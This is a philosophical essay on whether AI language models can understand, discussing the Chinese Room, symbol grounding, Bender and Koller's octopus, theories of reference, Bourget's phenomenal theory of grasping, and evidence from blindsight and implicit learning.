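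The two views also depend on each other. Chen and colleagues describe a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, so internal structure seems to count only if it guides what a system does. Testing abilities, in turn, requires some view about structure. An examiner who tests LOOK-UP and EQUATION with new times and a different gravity, but doesn't vary the colour of the falling object, has already decided what falling depends on. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two views are equivalent in practice.

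Block also imagined a computer that uses no table of stored conversations, but predicts everything a philosopher would say by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. The amount of computation it does need not grow explosively, but he doubted that it would be doing philosophy. He admitted that his argument for this was incomplete. To support it, he replaced the computer with a small person who speaks only Chinese and uses a manual to work out what English noises the philosopher would make. This is very close to the thought experiment that John Searle had published the year before.

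## The Chinese Room and the meaning of symbols

Block's conversation machine shows at most that one way of producing answers involves no understanding. Searle argued for the stronger claim that no program could produce understanding just by running. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) uses the example of programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burnt to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If asked whether he ate it, most people will say no, though the story doesn't state this. Schank's programs could answer such questions because they stored general information about what happens in restaurants. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story.

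He then imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English that tell him which characters to pass back. The rules identify characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another is a set of questions about it, and the characters he passes back are the answers. With practice and good rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English. He answers equally well in both languages but understands only the English.

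The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the argument roughly as follows.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of the argument. Programs are purely formal, meaning they operate on symbols according to their shape, or syntax. Minds have contents, or semantics, because thoughts are about things. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics, so no program is enough by itself for a mind. He uses the room to support the claim that syntax is not enough.

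Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine that thinks. But he thought that understanding depends on the brain's physical powers, as lactation depends on the chemistry of a gland. On this view, simulating a brain on a computer would not by itself produce understanding, just as simulating lactation does not produce milk. The comparison is not decisive, because a simulation of a pocket calculator does produce real sums, and deciding whether understanding is more like milk or a sum requires already knowing what understanding is.

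### The systems reply

Searle's critics at Berkeley answered that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the boxes of symbols, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain can.

Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle also objected that the systems reply makes understanding too common. A stomach, for example, processes information at some level of description, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

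The stomach objection is weak against the functional criterion, because a stomach cannot answer questions about hamburgers. The memorising objection is stronger, but it assumes that whatever happens inside a man is something he can do or know. As a counterexample, Jack Copeland suggests that parts of a cricketer's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a ball, though the cricketer couldn't solve them himself.

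David Cole adds that Searle left the conversation too vague. If somebody asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies won't give Searle's height, his breakfast or his opinions. If running the program produces understanding, that understanding belongs to somebody else, whose history and beliefs come from the program. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is therefore no evidence about what this other person understands, even if both depend on the same brain.

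This defence changes the claim that Searle attacked. According to strong AI, as the first premise states it, whatever runs the program understands, and the man who has memorised the rules is running it. In Cole's version, what understands is a mind that the running program creates. The thought experiment does not refute that version, but the defence gives no reason to believe it. Searle complained that the only reason anyone had offered was that the room gives the right answers, when the dispute was about whether right answers are enough.

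### The robot reply

Critics at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. A robot that could see and cook hamburgers might connect the Chinese word for hamburger to actual hamburgers. Searle first responded that this gives up strong AI, since it adds causal relations with the world to symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

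Jerry Fodor replied that Searle's answer shows only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link between the symbols and the world. Some other link might still give the symbols meaning. Searle's answer also has the same gap as before, because it infers that the robot doesn't understand from the fact that the man inside it doesn't. If somebody asks the robot what it can see, it may describe a friend across the street, while Searle will describe the walls of his room if they telephone him and ask the same question.

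Searle was right that the robot reply concedes that a program is not sufficient by itself for understanding. But this concession hardly bears on whether machines can understand, since a machine can have a camera as well as a program. Searle admitted that if a robot behaved like a person, we would naturally credit it with thoughts about the world, but he said we would stop once we learned that it ran on a formal program. That follows only if syntax can never become meaningful through its connections with the world, and the example of the man in the robot does not establish this.

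### Understanding and consciousness in Searle's conclusion

In 1980 Searle said that the man's symbols lacked *intentionality*, the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, whereas a general feeling of anxiety may not be about anything. He mentioned consciousness only in passing then, but in 2010 he wrote that the argument showed that running a program is not sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the original argument does not directly support this shift.

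Searle needs the further premise that intentionality depends on consciousness to get from one conclusion to the other. He held a version of this view, that a mental state can be about something only if it could become conscious. Many of his critics reject it.

Someone who denies that understanding requires consciousness can accept Searle's conclusion about consciousness without accepting the one about understanding. A neurologist who believes that experience depends on the chemistry of living cells, for example, will agree that no program can produce it. She may also think that understanding restaurants means being able to follow unfamiliar stories about them and answer what-if questions. In that case, a program could understand restaurants while feeling nothing. A robot might also have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language.

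Searle's Chinese Room cannot show that understanding requires experience, because the man in the room has no experience of what the Chinese characters mean and also can't translate them, follow a Chinese recipe, or order a hamburger in Beijing when he is hungry. A defender of the functional criterion can therefore agree that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese, and cite these missing abilities as the reason. To show that the missing experience matters, Searle would need a case in which only the experience was missing, or a separate argument that grasping a meaning is itself a conscious experience.

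### Words learned only from words

We can state Searle's worry about symbols without mentioning experience. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes decipher ancient scripts, because she knows what people are likely to write about. But if Chinese had to be her first language, every definition would send her to more characters she couldn't read. A zombie would have the same difficulty as a conscious person, so the learner must be missing *grounding*, a connection between symbols and the things they stand for, rather than experience.

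Harnad's solution starts from the senses. A system first forms copies of what reaches its sensors, and these copies let it tell one horse from another. It then learns, from examples and corrections, which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Once it has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it meets. A system can therefore learn most of its vocabulary from definitions, provided that it learns some words through its senses.

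Harnad judged grounding mainly by behaviour, namely whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols stand for. Much of his objection is therefore compatible with the functional criterion, since a system that cannot pick out a horse lacks an ability that most people who understand the word "horse" have. He added that even a system that passed this test might not have captured "subjective meaning".

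In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the Chinese Room objection to language models. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as recovering that intention from the expression. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

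The octopus can handle small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things after similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is and cannot help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar request.

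Bender and Koller made two claims. The first was that a system trained only on the form of language would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. This has turned out to be a poor forecast about chatbots, which now routinely give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up the pretence. But Othello-GPT used an internal representation of the board to make legal moves without memorising every game.

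They also claimed that the octopus would not have learned meaning, however well it performed. Othello-GPT does not refute this. Its training data would have been the same if the moves had recorded a ceremony in which people in black and white hats took places in a square and swapped hats by the same rules. The network learned the structure of the game, but nothing in that structure makes its symbols stand for discs rather than hats.

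### Meaning from use and meaning from history

*Inferential-role* theories hold that a word gets its meaning from its connections with other words and from the inferences it supports. "Kiwi" means what it does partly because it is linked to "bird" and "flightless". If these theories are right, a very large body of text is a good place to learn meanings, and following definitions from one word to the next may eventually be enough.

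Some evidence suggests that these connections reflect the world. Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* cites a study which found that language models trained only on text contain representations of places' geographic coordinates. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text also come to organise things in similar ways. A 2026 reanalysis found much less overall similarity after correcting for the size of the networks, but things that were close together in one model still tended to be close together in the other.

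Inferences cannot fully determine what a word refers to, however. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets drew the same inferences using the word "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because each community had been talking about a different liquid.

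*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses this idea to answer the objection about grounding. Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Their tracks don't refer to anyone. Now suppose that Luke, who has just read the same sentence and knows nothing else about Peano, sends it to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this. Luke's word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Language models are trained on text with the same kind of history, so their words may inherit their reference in the same way.

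Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that language models' words refer. The model would have to count as a member of the linguistic community, and even if its words refer to Peano, that would not settle whether the model itself refers to him. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam himself required speakers to have certain intentions, such as the intention to use a word for the same stuff as other people do.

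*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a language model's sentences, strictly speaking, have no meaning because the model lacks the intentions needed to give them one. When a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Similarly, in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the speaker's intention determines whether "she" refers to Sita or Maya. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words, because any sound or mark could have meant something else.

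This seems too hasty for the word "bat". A language model adjusts the word's features to the context, so if it has been writing about caves, it will go on to mention wings rather than cricket. Something in the model distinguishes the two meanings and affects what it writes next. Critics can deny that this is an intention, but they then need to explain what an intention would add.

Even if a model's words inherit their reference, that would not give the model much understanding. Luke can refer to Peano but understands almost nothing about him. A word's history may connect it to an object, but understanding the object also requires knowing how facts about it are related. Inferential-role theories emphasise this knowledge. A model trained only on text could have both the connection and the knowledge, and would then resemble someone who knows volcanoes only from books. Her words refer to volcanoes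 and she can explain why they erupt, but she might fail to recognise a small one.

### Pictures and actions

Many current models are not in the octopus's position, because their training includes images as well as text. A person can point a phone at an apple, and the model will name it and suggest a dessert. It therefore passes part of Harnad's test for the word "apple". Bender and Koller's argument concerned training on form alone, and they had already accepted that photographs could supply some of what was missing.

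Bender and Koller also imagined a model that reads all the Java programs on the website GitHub and then has to work out what a new program will do. They argued that it couldn't, because the text of a program does not show what happens when a computer runs it. Colleagues objected that programmers often include tests, which list inputs and the outputs they should produce. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. A model that can act by running its own code has more grounding, because it can check whether the code does what it was meant to do. The octopus is therefore no longer a good comparison, at least for code.

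Grounding of this kind varies from word to word. A model may have strong connections to code, weaker ones to apples, which it has processed in images but never handled, and only indirect ones to the smell of a stable. There is therefore no single answer to whether a model is grounded.

Searle would reply that a camera only supplies more symbols. Harnad thinks sensors and actions matter for what a system can do, but not for what it feels. In a blog post in *Doing and Feeling*, he compares a chatbot's reports on its internal states to a burglar alarm's, and says chatbots are remarkable for how well they use words, which is still unexplained.

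### A rulebook that nobody wrote

The journalist Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models refute Searle's argument. The rules in Searle's room link one meaningless shape to another, whereas a language model places each word in a "semantic space". In Wright's simplified example, the space has one axis for how deadly an animal is and another for its speed. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, so the distances reflect how similar the animals are in these two traits. Real models use thousands of dimensions and learn the positions in training rather than from a rulebook that someone wrote.

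Wright concludes that such a model has semantics as well as syntax. He answers the objection that the map only relates words to one another by pointing to models that can recognise an apple through a camera. He sets consciousness aside because nobody can test for it, and defines understanding as processing information with structures that work broadly like those behind human understanding.

This reply to Searle's argument fails. Searle wrote that nothing in the argument "depends upon the details of Schank's programs", and that it applied to any program. Instead of a rulebook that somebody wrote, the man's visitors could give him the 8 billion numbers of a small version of Llama 3, with instructions for multiplying and adding them. Producing one token would take roughly 16 billion steps of arithmetic, or about 500 years at one step per second. He would then have a piece of a Chinese word and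 not know what it meant. Given far more time, he could even carry out the training by hand, but he would learn no Chinese from it, because the semantic map on his scratch paper would be only numbers to him.

Kim draws a more careful conclusion from similar facts. The room persuades people partly through the picture of a man leafing through fixed rules for unrelated symbols, which no longer resembles the systems people apply it to. This weakens the intuition but does not refute the formal argument. Wright has mostly replaced Searle's picture of a program. To show that the new picture includes semantics, he needs a theory of the kind Searle rejected, in which a map of relations, either alone or connected to a camera, is enough for meaning.

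The origin of the rulebook does matter on some other views. Block could say that his machine's jokes belonged to the programmers who wrote them, but nobody wrote a language model's replies. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an internal state is really about something only if it has the right history, which learning can provide but a designer's decision cannot. Chen and colleagues treat causal history as an extra requirement that can be added to any account of understanding. For someone who adds it, the fact that a network learned its map from data strengthens the case that the network understands.

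Wright's point also helps the systems reply, which in 1980 had little support beyond the room's good answers. Experiments such as the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board now give another reason to credit a system with understanding, and the man's ignorance of Chinese does not weaken that reason.

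## Whether grasping something requires experience

The philosopher David Bourget has tried to separate the experience of understanding from the abilities that usually come with it, which the Chinese Room could not do. He describes people who have the right beliefs and can reason with them, but who don't grasp what they believe until they have a certain experience. If his account also covers machines, a system that feels nothing could predict and describe the world perfectly without grasping any of it.

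### Believing a fact without grasping it

One of Bourget's examples in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2015) is a smoker called Jane. She has smoked for over fifteen years, although government campaigns have told her all about the risks. Then a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer, and Jane gives up for good. Her estimate of the risk came from data about millions of people, so one more case should not have changed it. Bourget's explanation is that Jane had long believed that smoking was bad for her but had only now grasped it.

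Another example is Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. She knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and Bourget adds that she can't even imagine colours. She believes that ripe tomatoes are red and can draw more conclusions from this than most people who see tomatoes every day. When she leaves the room and sees one, she grasps what she already believed. Physicalists have to deny that Mary learns a new fact, but most agree that she had been missing something. Bourget suggests that she had been missing a grasp of the fact she already believed.

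He also describes learning at school that the sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth. He had no trouble believing this, but he grasped it better once he pictured a basketball beside an apple seed. Similarly, a student may check every line of a proof several times and accept that the conclusion follows before she sees that it does.

Perhaps Jane's feelings changed, rather than her grasp of the facts. Bourget accepts that emotions can change behaviour directly, but he doubts that this explains every such case. Charities show donors photographs of a few people in need because statistics about millions move hardly anyone, although the statistics describe far more suffering. Sympathy can't explain this, because the question is why the photographs arouse sympathy and the statistics don't. Bourget thinks donors grasp what the photographs show but fail to grasp the numbers.

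### Reasoning or experience

Bourget compares two explanations of what these people gain. According to the *inferential theory*, a person grasps something to the extent that her thought of it is connected in the right way, through reasoning, to her other thoughts and her intentions. Grimm's and Wilkenfeld's accounts of understanding are versions of this theory, which closely resembles the functional criterion. According to the *phenomenal theory*, which Bourget defends, to grasp something at a given moment is to have an experience with that thing as its content. On this theory, Mary still grasps redness when she is asleep because she is disposed to have the experience when she needs it.

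His first objection to the inferential theory is that nobody can say how much reasoning is enough to count as grasping a claim. The natural measure is the share of the claim's consequences that a person can infer, but this is always zero, because every claim has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many. By that measure, nobody grasps anything. If we instead count the consequences a person could infer if perfectly rational, everybody grasps everything.

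Weighting the consequences by importance easily fixes the arithmetic. If the most important consequence gets a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, the weights add up to 1, and someone who can infer only the first three scores 7/8. Deciding which consequences matter most is harder, and the answer probably depends on why the person wants to understand the claim.

Bourget also argues that a person can reason well about something without grasping it. He knows that the sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, and can infer that the sun is larger than his house and would make a bad tennis ball. But he doesn't feel that he grasps how big it is. He writes that the same things would have been running through his mind if the numeral had stood for a number ten times larger.

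A volume ten times as large would have changed what he could work out. A sphere with ten times the volume is about 2.15 times as wide, so he would have expected the sun to look more than twice as wide in the sky. Picturing the basketball also adds an ability. The sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and someone with the picture in mind can judge at a glance that a sunspot the size of the Earth would be a dot. Without it, she would first have to take the cube root of the ratio of their volumes. Bourget needs cases in which experience changes while abilities stay fixed, but judging the sunspot's size more quickly and easily is a change in ability.

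Conversely, he argues that a person can grasp something without being able to reason about it. He says that anyone who looks at a sheet of paper grasps its shape perfectly, even someone too weak at logic to infer that the shape is identical to itself. Readers may not share this intuition, since it would be odd to call someone's grasp perfect if they couldn't tell whether another sheet had the same shape or whether this one would fit through a slot.

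Critics have put a more extreme case to Bourget, in which a beaver has an experience of a complex proposition that it could never reason about. In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget compares the beaver to a person so absorbed by a sudden revelation that she can think of nothing else. He says that she grasps what she experiences, so perhaps the beaver does too. But unlike the beaver, she will be able to reason about her revelation in a minute or two.

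His objection about explanation is more serious. We naturally say that Jane gave up smoking *because* she grasped the danger. If grasping a danger just means being disposed to act on it, this explanation amounts to saying that she became disposed to act because she became disposed to act. The objection counts against the strict form of the functional criterion, on which understanding consists only of abilities. It has less force against Queloz and Beckmann, who can say that a change in Jane's mental model produced her new dispositions.

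### How well the phenomenal theory does

The phenomenal theory readily explains Mary's case, since she couldn't experience red before and now she can. It also explains why people struggle to grasp four-dimensional shapes or a million deaths, which nobody can picture. But it strictly limits what anyone can grasp. In his later paper, Bourget says that people can experience something as dangerous, living or bad, but cannot experience electrons, viruses or iPhones as such, since when we look at an iPhone we experience an iPhone shape.

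His revised theory therefore allows for partial grasp. A person grasps a thought to the extent that it is made up of experiences, or dispositions to have experiences, of close versions of all its parts. For example, a girl looking at a scale drawing of the sun and the Earth thinks that the sun is *that much* larger, meaning the difference she sees in the drawing. The drawing improves her grasp, but her grasp remains incomplete because she never experiences the sun's actual size.

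Abstract reasoning is the hardest case for the theory. Bourget imagines a student, Sue, who learns that one kind of fact "supervenes" on another if the first can never differ without a difference in the second. Her teacher asks whether the existence of a god who exists in every possible world would supervene on the number of stars. At first Sue can't tell, but after years of philosophy she sees that it would, because the god's existence never differs and so can't differ without a difference in the stars. This looks like a gain in reasoning rather than experience, but Bourget says she works it out in inner speech and experiences the logical structure of the words as she goes.

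Bourget says that consciousness is the medium in which people do such reasoning. Somebody might object that the language processing is responsible for the reasoning and just happens to be conscious. Bourget concedes that we can imagine the same processing without consciousness, but his claim is about people as they are.

That reply helps defend the theory, but another of Bourget's replies makes it harder to test. When critics say they notice no special experience while thinking about abstract subjects, he answers that most such experiences probably go unnoticed, because noticing them takes effort. He may be right, but the support for the theory came from experiences that people do notice, such as seeing a tomato or picturing a basketball. If its defenders can assume an unnoticed experience whenever someone grasps something, few observations could count against it.

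### Two listeners and an agave expert

Galen Strawson gave a simpler argument in his 1994 book *Mental Reality*. Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to the same news bulletin in French. Both hear the same sounds, but only Jacques experiences them as news. Strawson concludes that understanding-experience exists and goes beyond the experience of sounds.

The example makes it plausible that there is something it is like to understand speech, although part of the difference in experience may be in the hearing, since a French speaker also hears where each word ends. It doesn't show that understanding consists in that experience. Jacques can also answer questions about the news and Jack can't, so the difference in their understanding could be a matter of ability or of experience.

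In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, Michaela McSweeney, a philosopher at Boston University, accepts Bourget's arguments against the inferential theory but denies that having the right experience is enough to grasp something. She starts from the 2020 video of a police officer murdering George Floyd. Some people who already knew every relevant fact became angry, and then acted, only after watching it. She thinks they came closer to grasping what they believed because they matched what they saw with what they had been thinking. She calls this matching "fulfilment", a term from the philosopher Edmund Husserl.

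McSweeney's examples show why it matters to match experience with belief. In one, a woman who has learned all about agave plants from books without pictures can state how two species differ but can't tell them apart when she sees them. In another, Mary leaves her room and finds colour so overwhelming that it never occurs to her that this is the red she has read about. Mary has the experience and the belief but hasn't connected them, so McSweeney says she has not grasped anything new.

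McSweeney's account fits these cases better than Bourget's original theory does. But the agave expert also fails Harnad's test for grounding, because she cannot pick out the plants her words stand for. A defender of the functional criterion would agree that her understanding of agaves is incomplete, and would give that inability as the reason.

### Grasping as what-if reasoning

The philosopher Xingming Hu develops this point into a general reply in *Grasping a proposition*. Hu holds that a person grasps a claim if and only if she processes it in a way that enables the relevant what-if reasoning. For example, she should be able to say how other things would change if the claim held in altered circumstances, what would make the claim false, and what evidence would give her good reason to doubt it.

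Formal calculation alone does not meet this standard. A student may derive a = GM/r² from F = GMm/r² and F = ma, put in the Earth's mass and radius, and get 9.8 with little idea of what the letters mean. Hu says that this student hasn't grasped the law.

In a thought experiment that tests the phenomenal theory, Mary has a child who lives in the same room and knows no science. The child believes that ripe tomatoes are red because Mary says so. Mary, unlike the child, can say whether a tomato would still look red without the pigment lycopene, and whether a red one would look black under green light. She seems to grasp the claim better than the child does, although neither has ever seen red.

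Hu then imagines Mary outside the room, looking at red and green tomatoes and mistaking each colour for the other. She experiences red, but this has not improved her grasp. McSweeney's requirement of matching excludes this case, but not cases where Mary matches correctly only by a lucky guess or because a companion tells her. To exclude those too, the theory has to require that Mary can match colours to her beliefs reliably and by herself. Hu argues that this is an ability to answer what-if questions about her experiences, such as whether she would still have called this tomato red if it had been green. If so, the improved phenomenal theory is a special form of the inferential theory.

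This shows that grasping what tomatoes look like takes an ability as well as an experience, but not that the experience is unnecessary, because the what-if questions are about what Mary sees. Hu's case that grasping doesn't require experience relies on subjects that nobody can experience. If it did, he argues, nobody could grasp Fermat's Last Theorem, and Planck and Heisenberg would not have had a good grasp of quantum mechanics. The physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics, but Hu thinks he meant that people who grasp the theory still can't see how it could be true.

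Bourget accepts much of this supposedly absurd conclusion. He thinks that people can't fully grasp most abstract mathematics, and that a mathematician working in many dimensions uses two- or three-dimensional pictures as a guide. But he needs a way to distinguish experts from beginners, whose grasp is also partial. He suggests that an expert on the theory of knowledge has a better grasp of it than someone who has all the same experiences but reasons badly about it, because the expert has dispositions to call up relevant experiences. He describes these dispositions as "inference-like", which makes the two theories fairly similar.

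McSweeney suggests in a footnote that the two sides may be describing different things, while Hu insists that the disagreement is real. McSweeney's suggestion seems better to me for most of the cases. Mary lacks something before she leaves the room, and her child lacks something that Mary has. The word "grasp" can describe having either, and we don't have to treat one as the only kind of understanding.

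### The zombie physicist

Chen and colleagues discuss the view that experience can cause understanding without being part of it. Someone who came to understand an engine with the help of a diagram still understands it after losing the diagram, and another reader could have understood the engine without one. On this view, seeing the basketball helps a person grasp the sun's size by making the reasoning easier. Jane's and Sue's cases fit this view at least as well as they fit Bourget's.

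To tell whether experience is part of understanding or only a cause of it, we have to consider a case where experience is missing but everything it usually causes remains. A zombie physicist can work out that the Earth would orbit in about 141 days if the sun's mass suddenly doubled, design experiments, and notice when a student has learnt a formula by rote, but she has no conscious experience. She doesn't understand physics by Goldstein and Stanovsky's Definition 2, but only because that definition requires experience.

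Bourget's theory also implies that she grasps nothing, though he would give the case little weight. He uses "grasping" as a name for whatever feature real human cases share, as "fish" names a kind of animal whose nature biologists had to discover. He says that intuitions about zombies can't reveal that feature, and neither can the fact that people find it natural to say that chatbots understand, since people who know no biology also find it natural to call a whale a fish.

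This is a reasonable way to study human thought, but it limits what the theory can show about machines. If the zombie lacks what Bourget calls grasping but can still do everything a physicist does, we have learned that she thinks differently from us. Whether she understands physics depends on whether we use "understand" for the human process or for the competence.

Physics is also the subject in which her lack of experience matters least. Physicists define heat and colour by molecular motion and wavelength, partly so that their results don't depend on how things feel, and they have no experience of electrons either. She seems to understand electrons as well as her colleagues do, but it is much less clear whether she understands what it is to have a headache.

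### The feeling of understanding

None of these theories treats understanding as the "aha!" feeling that often accompanies it. For Bourget, to grasp that tomatoes are red is to experience tomatoes as red, not to experience oneself as understanding. He agrees that a person can have the feeling without grasping anything.

Philosophers of science distrusted such feelings long before this debate. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that empathy with a person is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining what that person does. A psychologist may use general principles to explain and predict a psychotic patient's behaviour without being able to imagine the patient's state of mind, and people often empathize strongly with someone whose character they have completely misjudged. Hempel concluded that understanding, in this sense, belongs to the psychology of explanation and not to its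 logic. De Regt agrees that the feeling is no guide but thinks Hempel dismissed too much along with it. Scientists have to choose approximations and build models before a theory explains anything, and to do this they must find the theory intelligible, which de Regt considers a matter of skill.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how far the feeling of understanding can mislead. In the first of twelve studies, published in 2002, sixteen Yale graduate students rated how well they understood 48 things, mostly devices, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then explained as fully as they could how some of these worked, such as a zip, a flush toilet or a helicopter, and rated themselves again. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards, and rated themselves a third time. Their ratings fell as they discovered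 how little they could explain. Undergraduates showed the same pattern, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. People judged much more accurately whether they knew a procedure, such as baking biscuits, or the plot of a film.

The basic effect has replicated well. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered experiments in which just over 1,000 people had to explain how political policies work. Participants again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. The experiments did not replicate an earlier study's finding that explaining also made people's political views less extreme.

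These results weaken Bourget's evidence, because in several of his examples the main sign that someone's grasp has improved is that it seems so to her. They don't refute him, since they concern the feeling that he sets aside. Rozenblit and Keil also found that people overestimated their understanding most for devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts. A vivid view of something can therefore make people think they understand it when they don't, and a picture of a basketball beside an apple seed might sometimes do the same.

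### What people can do without awareness

Blindsight shows that some intelligent responses don't require experience. After damage to the primary visual cortex, some patients report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, but do better than chance when asked to guess what is there. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who could point to lights in his blind area and tell an X from an O, while insisting that he was only guessing. Another patient, T.N., lost the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He could guess somewhat better than chance whether a face was happy or angry, but not whether it was male or female. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he had walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any of them.

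People can also learn patterns that they can't describe. The Transmitter's *The illusion of AI consciousness*, an essay by neuroscientists, gives the example of professional baseball players, who anticipate a pitch from the pitcher's slight movements, often without knowing which movements they use. In a 1967 experiment by Arthur Reber, volunteers memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They could then tell which new strings followed the rules with better than chance accuracy, though they found it hard to say what the rules were.

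Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent's 1984 study is especially useful here because it tested what-if questions separately. Volunteers ran a simulated sugar factory and tried to keep its output at 9,000 tonnes by changing the number of workers. The rule, which nobody told them, was

output = 2 × workers − previous output,

with workers in hundreds and output in thousands of tonnes, plus or minus a random 1,000 tonnes. After an output of 6,000 tonnes, for example, 800 workers would produce about 10,000. With practice, people became better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it would respond. Verbal instruction had the opposite effect, improving their answers but not their control. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found in 1995 that practised volunteers did well mainly in situations that they had already met, as if they had memorised a look-up table of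 successful moves.

### Masley's argument and the limits of the human evidence

In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), Andy Masley, a writer with a philosophy degree, makes the much broader claim that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Where they do, he says, they depend on aspects of what Block called access consciousness, and current AI models can replicate these. He doesn't claim that the models have experiences. He compares "understand" to "lift", which people now apply to forklifts without supposing that a forklift feels the weight.

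Masley argues against what he calls folk Cartesianism, after René Descartes. On this view, the mind is like a cinema in which a little observer watches experiences and thoughts go by, and all mental abilities come as a package that only such an observer could have. In an earlier post, *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, Masley says this view implies that a person knows what "blue" means only because she has seen blue things, so a machine with no experience can't know what any word means.

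The human evidence counts strongly against the package. People with blindsight can respond to objects without seeing them, and participants in the sugar factory study could control a system without being able to describe it. But this evidence doesn't fully support Masley's conclusion. The abilities of people with blindsight are limited, and usually appear only when an experimenter asks for a guess. As Block pointed out, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in his blind area. Bourget takes this kind of failure as a sign that consciousness matters for reasoning. Some researchers, including the philosopher Ian Phillips, argue that the patients have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to report.

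The learning experiments do not show learning without any experience, because the volunteers were fully conscious of the letters and the sugar output. They were unaware only of the rule, or at least unable to state it. What they learned was also often narrow. Masley himself says that many people use "thinking" mainly to mean carrying a line of reasoning through to a case one hasn't seen before. The volunteers who had practised managing the sugar factory did worst on such cases.

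The evidence also can't separate experience from access, which Masley's argument requires it to do. *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) discusses research on conscious and unconscious processing in people, which links consciousness to functions such as the wide availability of information, monitoring one's own thinking, and agency. This fits Masley's view that the useful part of consciousness is functional. But blindsight removes both the experience of seeing and much of the access to visual information. No experiment has removed a person's experience, left those functions intact, and checked whether the person still understands.

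In his earlier post, Masley instead imagines surgeons replacing his neurons one at a time with silicon chips that send exactly the same signals. He would behave as before and still say that he saw a tree, so he concludes that his experience would probably survive too. If this argument works, it shows that a machine with the right organisation would be conscious. It doesn't show that a machine could understand without being conscious, and it makes the zombie physicist less plausible.

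The Transmitter's neuroscientists use much of the same evidence as Masley but reach a different conclusion. They argue that because complex behaviour can occur without awareness, a chatbot's fluent and caring replies are no evidence that it experiences anything. This inference is valid, but it doesn't support their further claim that chatbots comfort people "without any real comprehension" unless comprehension requires experience.

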